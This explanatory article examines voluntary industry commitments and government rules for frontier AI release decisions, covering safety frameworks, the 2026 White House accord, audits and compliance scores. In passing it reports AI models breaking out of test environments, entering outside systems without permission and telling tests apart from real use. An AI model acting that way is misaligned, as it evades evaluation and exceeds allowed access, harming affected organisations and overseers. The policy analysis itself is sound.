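# Voluntary industry commitments and government rules for AI model release: who should set the safety thresholds and the test methods

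## What has to be decided before an AI model is released?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. Before a company releases one, somebody has to decide how much danger is acceptable, which test would reveal that danger, and what should follow from a bad result. These decisions can be subject to voluntary commitments, which are public promises that companies make without being legally required to, and to external rules, which a government imposes and can enforce. Because the decisions call for different kinds of judgement, neither approach is necessarily better for all of them. Someone might trust a company's engineers to design a test for help with bioweapons, but not want the company to decide how large a risk of a bioweapon attack the public should accept.

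### What counts as a frontier model, and what counts as release

The set of frontier models changes as more capable models are released. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defined frontier models as the most capable foundation models (large models, costly to train, that can power many different applications). Its examples included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both of which newer models overtook long ago. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, and sets no figure for a model's size or the computing power used to train it.

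Legislators often want a threshold that is easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, places stricter duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) accept compute thresholds as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. They argue against using them to approve or refuse a release, because the amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger.

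"Release" can also mean several things. The release condition is the form in which a company makes a model available, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. With open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and run or alter the model on their own machines. With public access, anyone can use the model through an app or a programming interface, but the company keeps the weights and can watch for misuse, close accounts and add safeguards later. A company can also restrict a model to vetted users, such as security researchers whose identity it has checked.

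Open weights are the hardest case, because nobody can recall them once they are published. Users can also remove the safeguards by retraining the model, so a developer who plans to publish the weights has to judge how the model would behave without those safeguards.

Internal use, where only the company's own staff work with the model, is at the other end of the scale. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how they decide to do so. A check that happens only at public launch may therefore come after the model is already in use.

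Developers test for dangerous abilities before release because they would otherwise discover them only after the damage was done. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Testers look at abilities rather than harm itself, partly because a new model has no accident record and partly because nobody could run the experiment that would measure harm directly. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, described that experiment. Researchers would give determined people without expertise a model and some basic equipment, tell them to produce and release a chemical or biological weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Testers can approximate this with laboratory tasks on a safer organism or, much more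 cheaply, with questions about chemistry and biology.

### The seven steps of a release decision

Taken apart, the decision looks like this:

1. Which harms count? Mainly a value judgement.
2. How much risk of those harms is tolerable? Mainly a value judgement.
3. Which capability stands in for that risk? Mainly technical.
4. How should testers measure the capability? Mainly technical.
5. Who runs the test? Partly technical, since few people have the skill, but largely a matter of whom to trust.
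6. Who reads the result? Technical when the result is clear, a value judgement when it is not.
7. What follows? Mainly a value judgement.

Scientists can work out which harms a model might cause, but their findings alone can't determine which of those harms should delay its release. Koessler and colleagues raise the question of whether a worker who loses a job to AI counts as harmed by the release, or only the victim of an attack that the model made possible. The period over which harms are counted also has to be decided, because a twelve-month count would miss a bioweapons project that takes several years. Companies have mostly chosen to focus on large catastrophes. There are good reasons for that choice, but it doesn't follow from test results alone. Bengio and colleagues found that most company policies concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks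 and models that act autonomously, while a minority also cover harms such as large-scale unlawful discrimination.

Someone must then decide how much risk is tolerable. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and a risk threshold is the amount of expected harm above which a release is unacceptable. Setting one requires weighing possible deaths against benefits, deciding how much cost a precaution is worth, and choosing how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. Measurement can settle little of this, and regulators in older industries have set very different thresholds. Koessler and colleagues report that, for accidents that kill 1,000 people, British regulators of dangerous-goods transport accept a likelihood of one in a million per year, while Swiss regulators of fixed installations and tunnels accept one in a hundred billion. Differences between the activities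 seem unlikely to explain a 100,000-fold gap.

Ziosi and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in aviation. AI has had no equivalent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no single authoritative and generally accepted set of thresholds for severe risk, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, though they also urge companies to start experimenting. Even without an agreed threshold, a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it wrote that level down.

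A release decision also needs a baseline to compare the model's risk with. Many developers count only marginal risk, the danger a new model adds to what already exists. That seems fair to the developer, who did not create the existing danger, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that the baseline keeps shifting. If each company compares its model with its competitors' latest, every release can pass while the total danger rises.

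### A death rate and a speed limit

Developers cannot measure a model's risk directly, so they use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards or stop a release. The Carnegie Endowment's example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

Suppose a country sets a risk threshold for its roads of no more than 50 deaths a year per million inhabitants. Police cannot enforce that threshold on individual drivers because a death rate cannot be measured for a single passing car. So the country also sets a speed limit, say 50 kilometres an hour in towns, which corresponds to a capability threshold for an AI model. Speed strongly affects the number of deaths, and an officer can measure it with a radar gun.

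A capability threshold, like a speed limit, is an imperfect substitute for a limit on risk. A speed limit of fifty is too high on ice, and fewer people would die under the same limit if cars had better brakes. A model's danger also depends on things outside the model, such as how many malicious people can reach it and how well society has prepared. A capability threshold that was sensible last year may therefore be too loose or too strict now, even if the model hasn't changed.

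Somebody also has to work out how the capability thresholds relate to the risk threshold, and for AI that calculation remains rough. Koessler and colleagues complained in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could possibly lead to disaster and paid less attention to how likely that was. They advised companies to write down a risk threshold and use it to help set the capability thresholds, but to base actual decisions mainly on the capability thresholds because risk estimates were too unreliable. Writing down the risk threshold makes explicit how much risk is considered acceptable. A company that publishes only capability thresholds has still accepted some level of risk, much as a government that announces only a speed limit has accepted some number of deaths.

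Unlike a speed limit, which governs how people drive, a capability threshold concerns what a model could do at its full ability, and that is harder to measure. The test method covers the tasks, tools, computing budget, number of trials and scoring used to measure a capability. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Without it, testers underestimate what the model can do. The Carnegie Endowment warns that a model which seems to lack an ability may show it after different prompts, further training or access to more tools. Tests can also overestimate a model's ability if it has memorised answers that were on the web. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability.

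The usual remedy is a buffer, which means acting when tests suggest that the model is near the threshold instead of waiting for proof that it has crossed it. The right size for the buffer again depends partly on how much caution people want. Still, in most disagreements about a test method, one specialist can show that another is wrong, which is rarely possible when they disagree about what death rate is tolerable.

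### Running the test and acting on it

An evaluator is a person or body that tests a model, such as a team inside the company, a hired outside group or a government institute. An auditor is an outside body that checks whether a company follows a stated standard or its own policy, and it may do this without ever using the model.

Outside assessors may not be independent. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early audits in which the developer chose and paid the external assessor, defined the scope of the work and might have been able to veto publication of bad results. Handing everything to a government would not fully solve the problem either, because companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on who might want to misuse them.

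Interpreting a test result is probably a formality when the model fails every task, but it takes judgment when the result is inconclusive. In 2025 several developers said they could not rule out that further testing would show their new models had crossed a capability threshold, and they added safeguards as a precaution. An equally competent reader could have judged the same evidence to be a pass. Whoever interprets the result therefore decides whether the company or the public gets the benefit of the doubt.

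Many policies use if-then commitments, which state in advance that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place before release. The protections vary a good deal. In the policies that Bengio and colleagues compared, a "high" rating meant no release at Meta and extra safeguards and security controls at OpenAI, though the two companies define "high" differently. Other possible consequences include release under narrower conditions, a report to an agency or a halt to development.

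### Promises, laws and the forms between them

The Carnegie Endowment observes that an if-then commitment can have the same wording whether a company adopts it voluntarily or a regulator enforces it. What a rule requires is therefore a separate question from whether it is legally binding.

Voluntary commitments usually take the form of a safety framework, a published policy in which a company states its capability thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. Companies also make joint commitments, and the best-known recent one is the September 2026 accord, or "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which six companies signed at the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). At the other extreme, an external rule can give a government the whole decision, for example through an agency that tests models and can block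 them.

Several arrangements fall between voluntary commitments and government rules. A law can let a company write its own safety policy and then require the company to follow it. California's frontier AI law works roughly this way. Singer and colleagues describe it as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies verify their claims. Companies, officials and outside experts can also write a code together, backed by a law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it helps a company comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory.

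The third mixed form is the self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test models before deployment.

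AI companies disagree on what form oversight of model releases should take. According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic proposes a new agency with the power to block a release. Google prefers a supervised industry body, with developers certifying their own models to it, and Meta rejects any review before release.

The table shows who decides each step under each form. It draws the forms in their plain versions, and real arrangements often mix them.

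| Step | Voluntary commitment | Law enforcing a company's own policy | Joint code backed by law | Supervised industry body | External rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | Company | Law in outline, company in detail | Law and code | Body, agency approves | Law |
| Tolerable risk | Company | Company | Company, within the code's terms | Body, agency approves | Law or agency |
| Stand-in capability | Company | Company | Company, within the code's terms | Body | Agency |
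| Test method | Company | Company | Company, to the code's standard | Body | Agency |
| Who runs the test | Company or its chosen evaluator | Company or its chosen evaluator | Company, plus outside evaluators in set cases | Body, or company certifying itself | Agency or an approved evaluator |
| Who reads the result | Company | Company, government can check | Company, then regulator | Body | Agency |
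| What follows | Company | Company, bound by its own policy | Company, regulator can enforce | Body, agency can overrule | Agency |

A law can constrain a company tightly and still let it decide how much risk is tolerable. If a statute only requires developers to follow the safety thresholds they set for themselves, a developer that misses its own strict threshold breaks the law, while one that meets a lax threshold does not, even if the first developer's model is safer.

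## What have AI companies promised one another and governments?

AI companies have made four joint commitments that relate to the release of frontier models. The White House obtained the first in 2023, and companies made the second at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. The White House obtained the third in September 2026, and a meeting with King Charles III led to the fourth that December. Only the Seoul commitments call for safety thresholds, and each company sets its own.

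| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 | Dumfries House, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | Nobody | Each company | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who sets the test method | Each company, with advice from outside experts | Each company | Each company | Nobody |
| Who checks | Outside experts join the tests, but nobody checks compliance | Each company, under its own framework | Internal team, hired auditor or evaluator, board committee | No checker announced |
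| What a breach costs | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | Unclear |

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The one most relevant to release decisions was on red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack or misuse a model to find out what harm it could do. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies would red-team every major public release within scope, using both their own staff and independent experts. The tests would cover help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, the model's ability to copy itself, and societal harms such as discrimination.

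The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, share information about risks with one another and with governments, and label AI-generated sound and images. They agreed to publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety tests they had run. The last two commitments were to do research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

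The July text covered only models "within scope", which, according to Ee and O'Brien in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, meant models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company that trailed the leaders could therefore have released one model after another without having to red-team them. A later version compares each new model with the most advanced model of the company making the promise. This brings in the trailing companies, but it still leaves out any model that is no stronger overall than its maker's best. For example, if a company retrained an old model on virology papers, the result might be worse than its flagship at almost everything but much better at designing a virus, and the promise would not cover it.

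The companies also promised to look for dangers but did not say what they would do if they found any. Ee and O'Brien noted that the commitments left open whether senior staff had to see the red-teaming results before approving a release. The commitments also left unclear whether outside experts would test the final model or an earlier version that further training might change. The companies said only that they would release model weights when they intended to, and gave no criteria for deciding when they should. They probably could not have agreed on a common rule, because Meta was already publishing the weights of some of its most advanced models while most of the others withheld theirs.

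The companies made more progress on test methods. They acknowledged that safety evaluation was still "an open area of scientific inquiry" and promised to join a forum for developing shared standards. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, whose aims included independent and standardised evaluations. So by the end of July 2023 some of the leading companies had a forum for agreeing on test methods, but nobody had proposed one for agreeing on how much risk was acceptable.

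The companies intended these commitments to be temporary, lasting "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". That wording doesn't specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that a law in Europe or California had already released it from its promise everywhere. Ee and O'Brien thought it too early to tell whether the commitments would help or hinder regulation.

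### Seoul and the company frameworks

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a severe risk would count as "intolerable". Each company sets its own thresholds, so one could choose a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe and another one in a million without either breaking the commitments.

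METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. The first company policy appeared that September, two months after the White House announcement. A few companies were experimenting with frameworks before the Seoul summit, where twenty companies committed to them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025, checking each for nine elements. The frameworks came from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

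| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the model when deployed | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A policy for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Elicitation of the model's full ability | 7 |

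The twelve companies' frameworks differ most on the elements that could stop a model's deployment. Three have no capability thresholds, and three have no conditions for halting deployment. All twelve describe safeguards and some kind of oversight, and all allow later changes, which some companies have since used to weaken their frameworks.

The low count for elicitation is the most worrying for anyone who wants to rely on the tests. Magic and xAI have capability thresholds but no commitment to elicit the model's full ability. According to METR, they are also the two companies that rely most heavily on numerical benchmarks. A model can stay under a numerical threshold simply because the testers did not try very hard, even though such a threshold looks stricter than a verbal one.

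Most of the frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and many also cover AI that automates AI research. Beyond that, they vary. Google DeepMind's framework also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), while Cohere's concentrates on more everyday harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

Companies' thresholds differ even for the same kind of weapon. In the versions METR compared, Anthropic's lower threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's "high" threshold was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Microsoft's "high" level included meaningful help to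 a person with some scientific education in making a known weapon, or to an expert in making a new one. These abilities are roughly similar, but nobody has said how much help is "significant" or "meaningful". Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that the science is young and companies need flexibility. That is a reasonable argument against picking a number too early, but qualitative thresholds also let a company's own staff decide where the threshold lies after they have seen the test results.

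The companies' baselines also differ, and this may matter more than the adjectives. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Neither baseline changes when a competitor releases a dangerous model. Meta asked whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a plain reading, a model that gives the same help as a rival's existing model does not uniquely enable anything, so it could exceed OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's.

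These frameworks began as promises, but lawmakers in California and the EU have since built on them. Signatories to the EU's code of practice, for instance, commit to defining measurable risk tiers.

### The September 2026 accord

The next joint commitment followed a series of hacking incidents. Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

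On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an accord at the White House with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. News reports give it two titles, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

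Zuckerberg had the idea for the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg sat next to the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, at that dinner, later discussed principles with Huang, and sent a draft to the other executives before they met Trump for lunch. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos came to the lunch, but their companies, which had both joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

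The text is about a page long. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and that stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
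2. an internal team that ensures the controls are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are operating as intended;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the four steps into law.

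In some ways this is a stronger promise than the one from 2023. The controls apply during training as well as after release, so they should catch problems while only the company's own staff are using a model. The promise covers a model even if it does not beat its maker's previous best. An outsider also looks at the company's controls, whereas in 2023 outsiders only helped to attack the model. Many of these steps were not new for the signatories, though. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies were already taking some of them or had promised them before.

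The accord is weaker on thresholds than the Seoul commitments. The signatories agreed to monitor capabilities, but they did not agree on a level of capability that would stop a release, or to name levels of their own. A company could carry out all four steps and still release a very dangerous model.

The phrase "operating as intended" limits what an auditor can find, because the company decides what it intends. If a company's control against bioweapons is a filter that blocks questions about ten named pathogens, an auditor can try all ten, see the filter block each one, and correctly report that the control is operating as intended. The auditor was not hired to judge whether ten pathogens were enough. A financial auditor, by contrast, compares a company's books with accounting rules that somebody else wrote.

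The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also ambiguous. A company could apparently satisfy the third step by letting an outsider either test the model or inspect records of the company's own tests. Inspecting records is likely to be cheaper and less intrusive.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He announced no enforcement mechanism, as Duball noted, and no penalties. Asked about harmful uses, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could go after bad actors, but that is different from holding a developer to its commitments. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers and might be best placed to act on a broken public promise. For now, a company that broke its commitments would face some embarrassment and perhaps lose some goodwill in Washington.

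### Deadlines without a standard

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some on 3 December 2026 with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

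The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask a signatory in January whether it has hired an auditor. But the pledges remain voluntary, and LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it was unknown what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. There is also no date by which the auditors must finish their work.

The order of the deadlines is also odd. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. This may be practical, since finding a qualified firm takes time and an auditor could point out gaps in a draft standard. But an auditor that helps a client write its standard and then reports on whether the client meets it is partly reviewing its own work.

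Supporters of the accord tend to see it as a sensible first move. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but added that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord was intended to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Zuckerberg called it "a start" and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. Congress was at an impasse and Trump opposed federal legislation, so the realistic alternative in September was probably no new federal commitment of any kind.

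Some critics object to relying on the companies at all. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Pascal says competition pushes companies into unsafe decisions and the public suffers the consequences. If so, audits can document those decisions but do little to remove the competitive pressure behind them.

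Auditors have a narrower complaint. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a commentary in Fortune, pointed out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the largest risks, and still publish a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties before the work begins, published methods, and independent review of the assessors' work.

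Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules about who may audit would probably bring it business. A second auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing in part that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper and sloppier competitors. Both have a commercial interest, but anyone can verify the gap they describe by reading the accord. Desai also concedes that judging a frontier model takes both people who understand how models behave and how attackers use them and people who know how to examine a company's controls, which does not favour traditional audit firms.

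These proposals would improve auditing but would not set the standard that auditors check against. Even a fully independent, well-qualified auditor would still check whether the company's controls work as the company intends. The signatories might eventually agree on a common standard at their regular meetings, but the companies themselves would have written it.

### The Dumfries House Principles

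In December 2026, several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed ten principles for responsible AI development. King Charles had invited them to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit focused on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. Microsoft had not joined the September accord.

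The principles are much broader than anything in the earlier commitments. LaCasse reports that the developers promised to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", keep humans in control of them and protect the environment, and that other principles concern prudence, fairness and human dignity. It is unclear whether any of the principles bind the signatories.

Most developers would endorse these aims anyway, which may be why they could agree on them in two months. At the signing, for example, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AI should be a tool for science and human progress, not an autonomous entity to which people risk ceding control. To apply that to a release, a developer would have to decide what counts as losing control of a model, how to test for it, and how unlikely it must be before the model can be released.

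## Have AI companies kept their safety promises?

AI companies have kept many of their promises, mainly those that cost little or that customers reward. They have done worse on promises that are expensive or that outsiders cannot check, and several have weakened or added conditions to commitments that might have delayed a future release.

### Scores for the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Red-teaming, for example, became three indicators: whether a company tested its model with its own staff, whether it brought in outsiders, and whether the tests covered all the listed dangers. For each of the 480 pairs of company and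 indicator, two researchers independently looked for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and gave a one or a zero. They agreed on 76% of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

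Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. The second lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. The highest, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies made no such models and received full marks anyway. Labelling accounts for four of the 30 indicators, so a company that made only text models started with 13 percentage points, which equals Apple's total score.

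Companies did worse on the indicators that bear most on a release decision than the averages suggest. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger on the list, and only those two had agreements that let a government institute test their models. By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market them.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, so it does not prove that a company broke its promise. A company may have a good programme for catching spies among its staff and keep quiet about it for security reasons. Only one of the eight commitments asked companies to publish anything. The scores can also be too generous. A company that spent ten hours on red-teaming could earn the same point as one that spent ten thousand. Meta received the point for protecting children because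 it works with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study also cannot show that the promises changed the companies' behaviour, because it has no measurements from before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that followed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices simply fitted the commitments better.

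### Grades for the safety frameworks

The nonprofit SaferAI assessed how much the companies' safety frameworks commit them to in the first place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework was scored from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and a firm "we will" earned more than "we may consider".

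Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but the standard is deliberately demanding, and aviation had decades to develop its practices. It may be fairer to compare the companies with their peers. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

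Copying the best available provisions would help companies least with thresholds. A company that did so would score 75% on governance (who decides and who checks) but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Companies can copy the audit committees that banks use, but they have no comparable model for deciding what probability of an AI-assisted epidemic is acceptable.

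SaferAI graded documents, so its scores can be too low for a company that is careful in practice but vague on paper, and too high for one that writes a good framework but doesn't act on it. It also gave frameworks credit for having a threshold, even one too high to catch a dangerous model. The ranking changes with the evidence used. SaferAI put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and it graded Anthropic on a May 2025 policy that the company has since replaced.

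### Reports that came late or not at all

Some failures are clear without a scoring rubric. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework and had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. They also report that xAI had committed in its framework to sharing results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results.

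xAI's draft safety framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded them in tests of hacking ability. The final version, which xAI published in August 2025, left out the thresholds.

In other cases, companies used their own definitions to decide whether a release required a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing it as experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model.

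### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic had made one of the clearest promises to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, traces that commitment to the first version of the policy.

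On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy with a third version, which it has since revised four times. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

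Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ considerably from its own commitments. One threshold covers a model that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt protection that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, probably including the fourth of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. It promises that its own protections will be at least as strong as those it already uses for a less dangerous threshold and will cover more kinds of misuse. It also promises to advise policymakers.

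Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately produce a result none of them wants. It argues that the danger to the public depends on every developer, so if one paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company that paused would also no longer be able to do safety research on the best models, in Anthropic's view. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

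The strength of the argument depends on the kind of harm. Suppose Anthropic withholds a model that could help someone build a weapon, and a rival sells an equally capable one with poor safeguards. An attacker would use the rival's model, so the pause would prevent little. If the danger is instead that a model sabotages the research of the company that built it, a pause would remove that danger at Anthropic even if nobody else paused.

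The new policy added some duties. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and must say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if rival models are just as dangerous. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and a separate trust that helps govern the company must approve it. These duties make the company's reasoning easier to inspect, but they would not stop a release the way the old promise was supposed to.

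### Two companies and a three-month delay

A hypothetical example shows why a safety promise is hard for one company to keep alone. Companies A and B have each trained a model that their own tests cannot show to be safe, and adding good safeguards would take three months. The market is worth $12 billion. If both companies release at the same time, now or in three months, they split it evenly. If only one releases now, it gets $10 billion and the other gets $2 billion. Each release without safeguards also costs A and B $2 billion each, through lawsuits and public anger at the whole industry.

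The table gives what each company ends up with, in billions of dollars.

| | B delays | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | A 6, B 6 | A 0, B 8 |
| A releases now | A 8, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

Whatever B does, A earns 2 more by releasing now than by delaying: 8 instead of 6 if B delays, and 2 instead of 0 if B releases. The same holds for B. Both therefore release and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had delayed.

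Now suppose A publicly promises to delay whatever happens. B still prefers 8 to 6, so it releases. A earns nothing by keeping its word and would earn 2 by breaking it, and its investors and staff will notice. A may have been sincere when it made the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus similarly. On that reading, the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own, and it tells investors that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

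The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If customers punished a lone early release so heavily that B earned only 5 from it, B would prefer to wait as long as A did. Companies may keep some promises so reliably because they gain nothing by breaking them. Reporting a model's capabilities, for example, helps to sell it, so no company has a reason to stop.

#### Making the promise conditional

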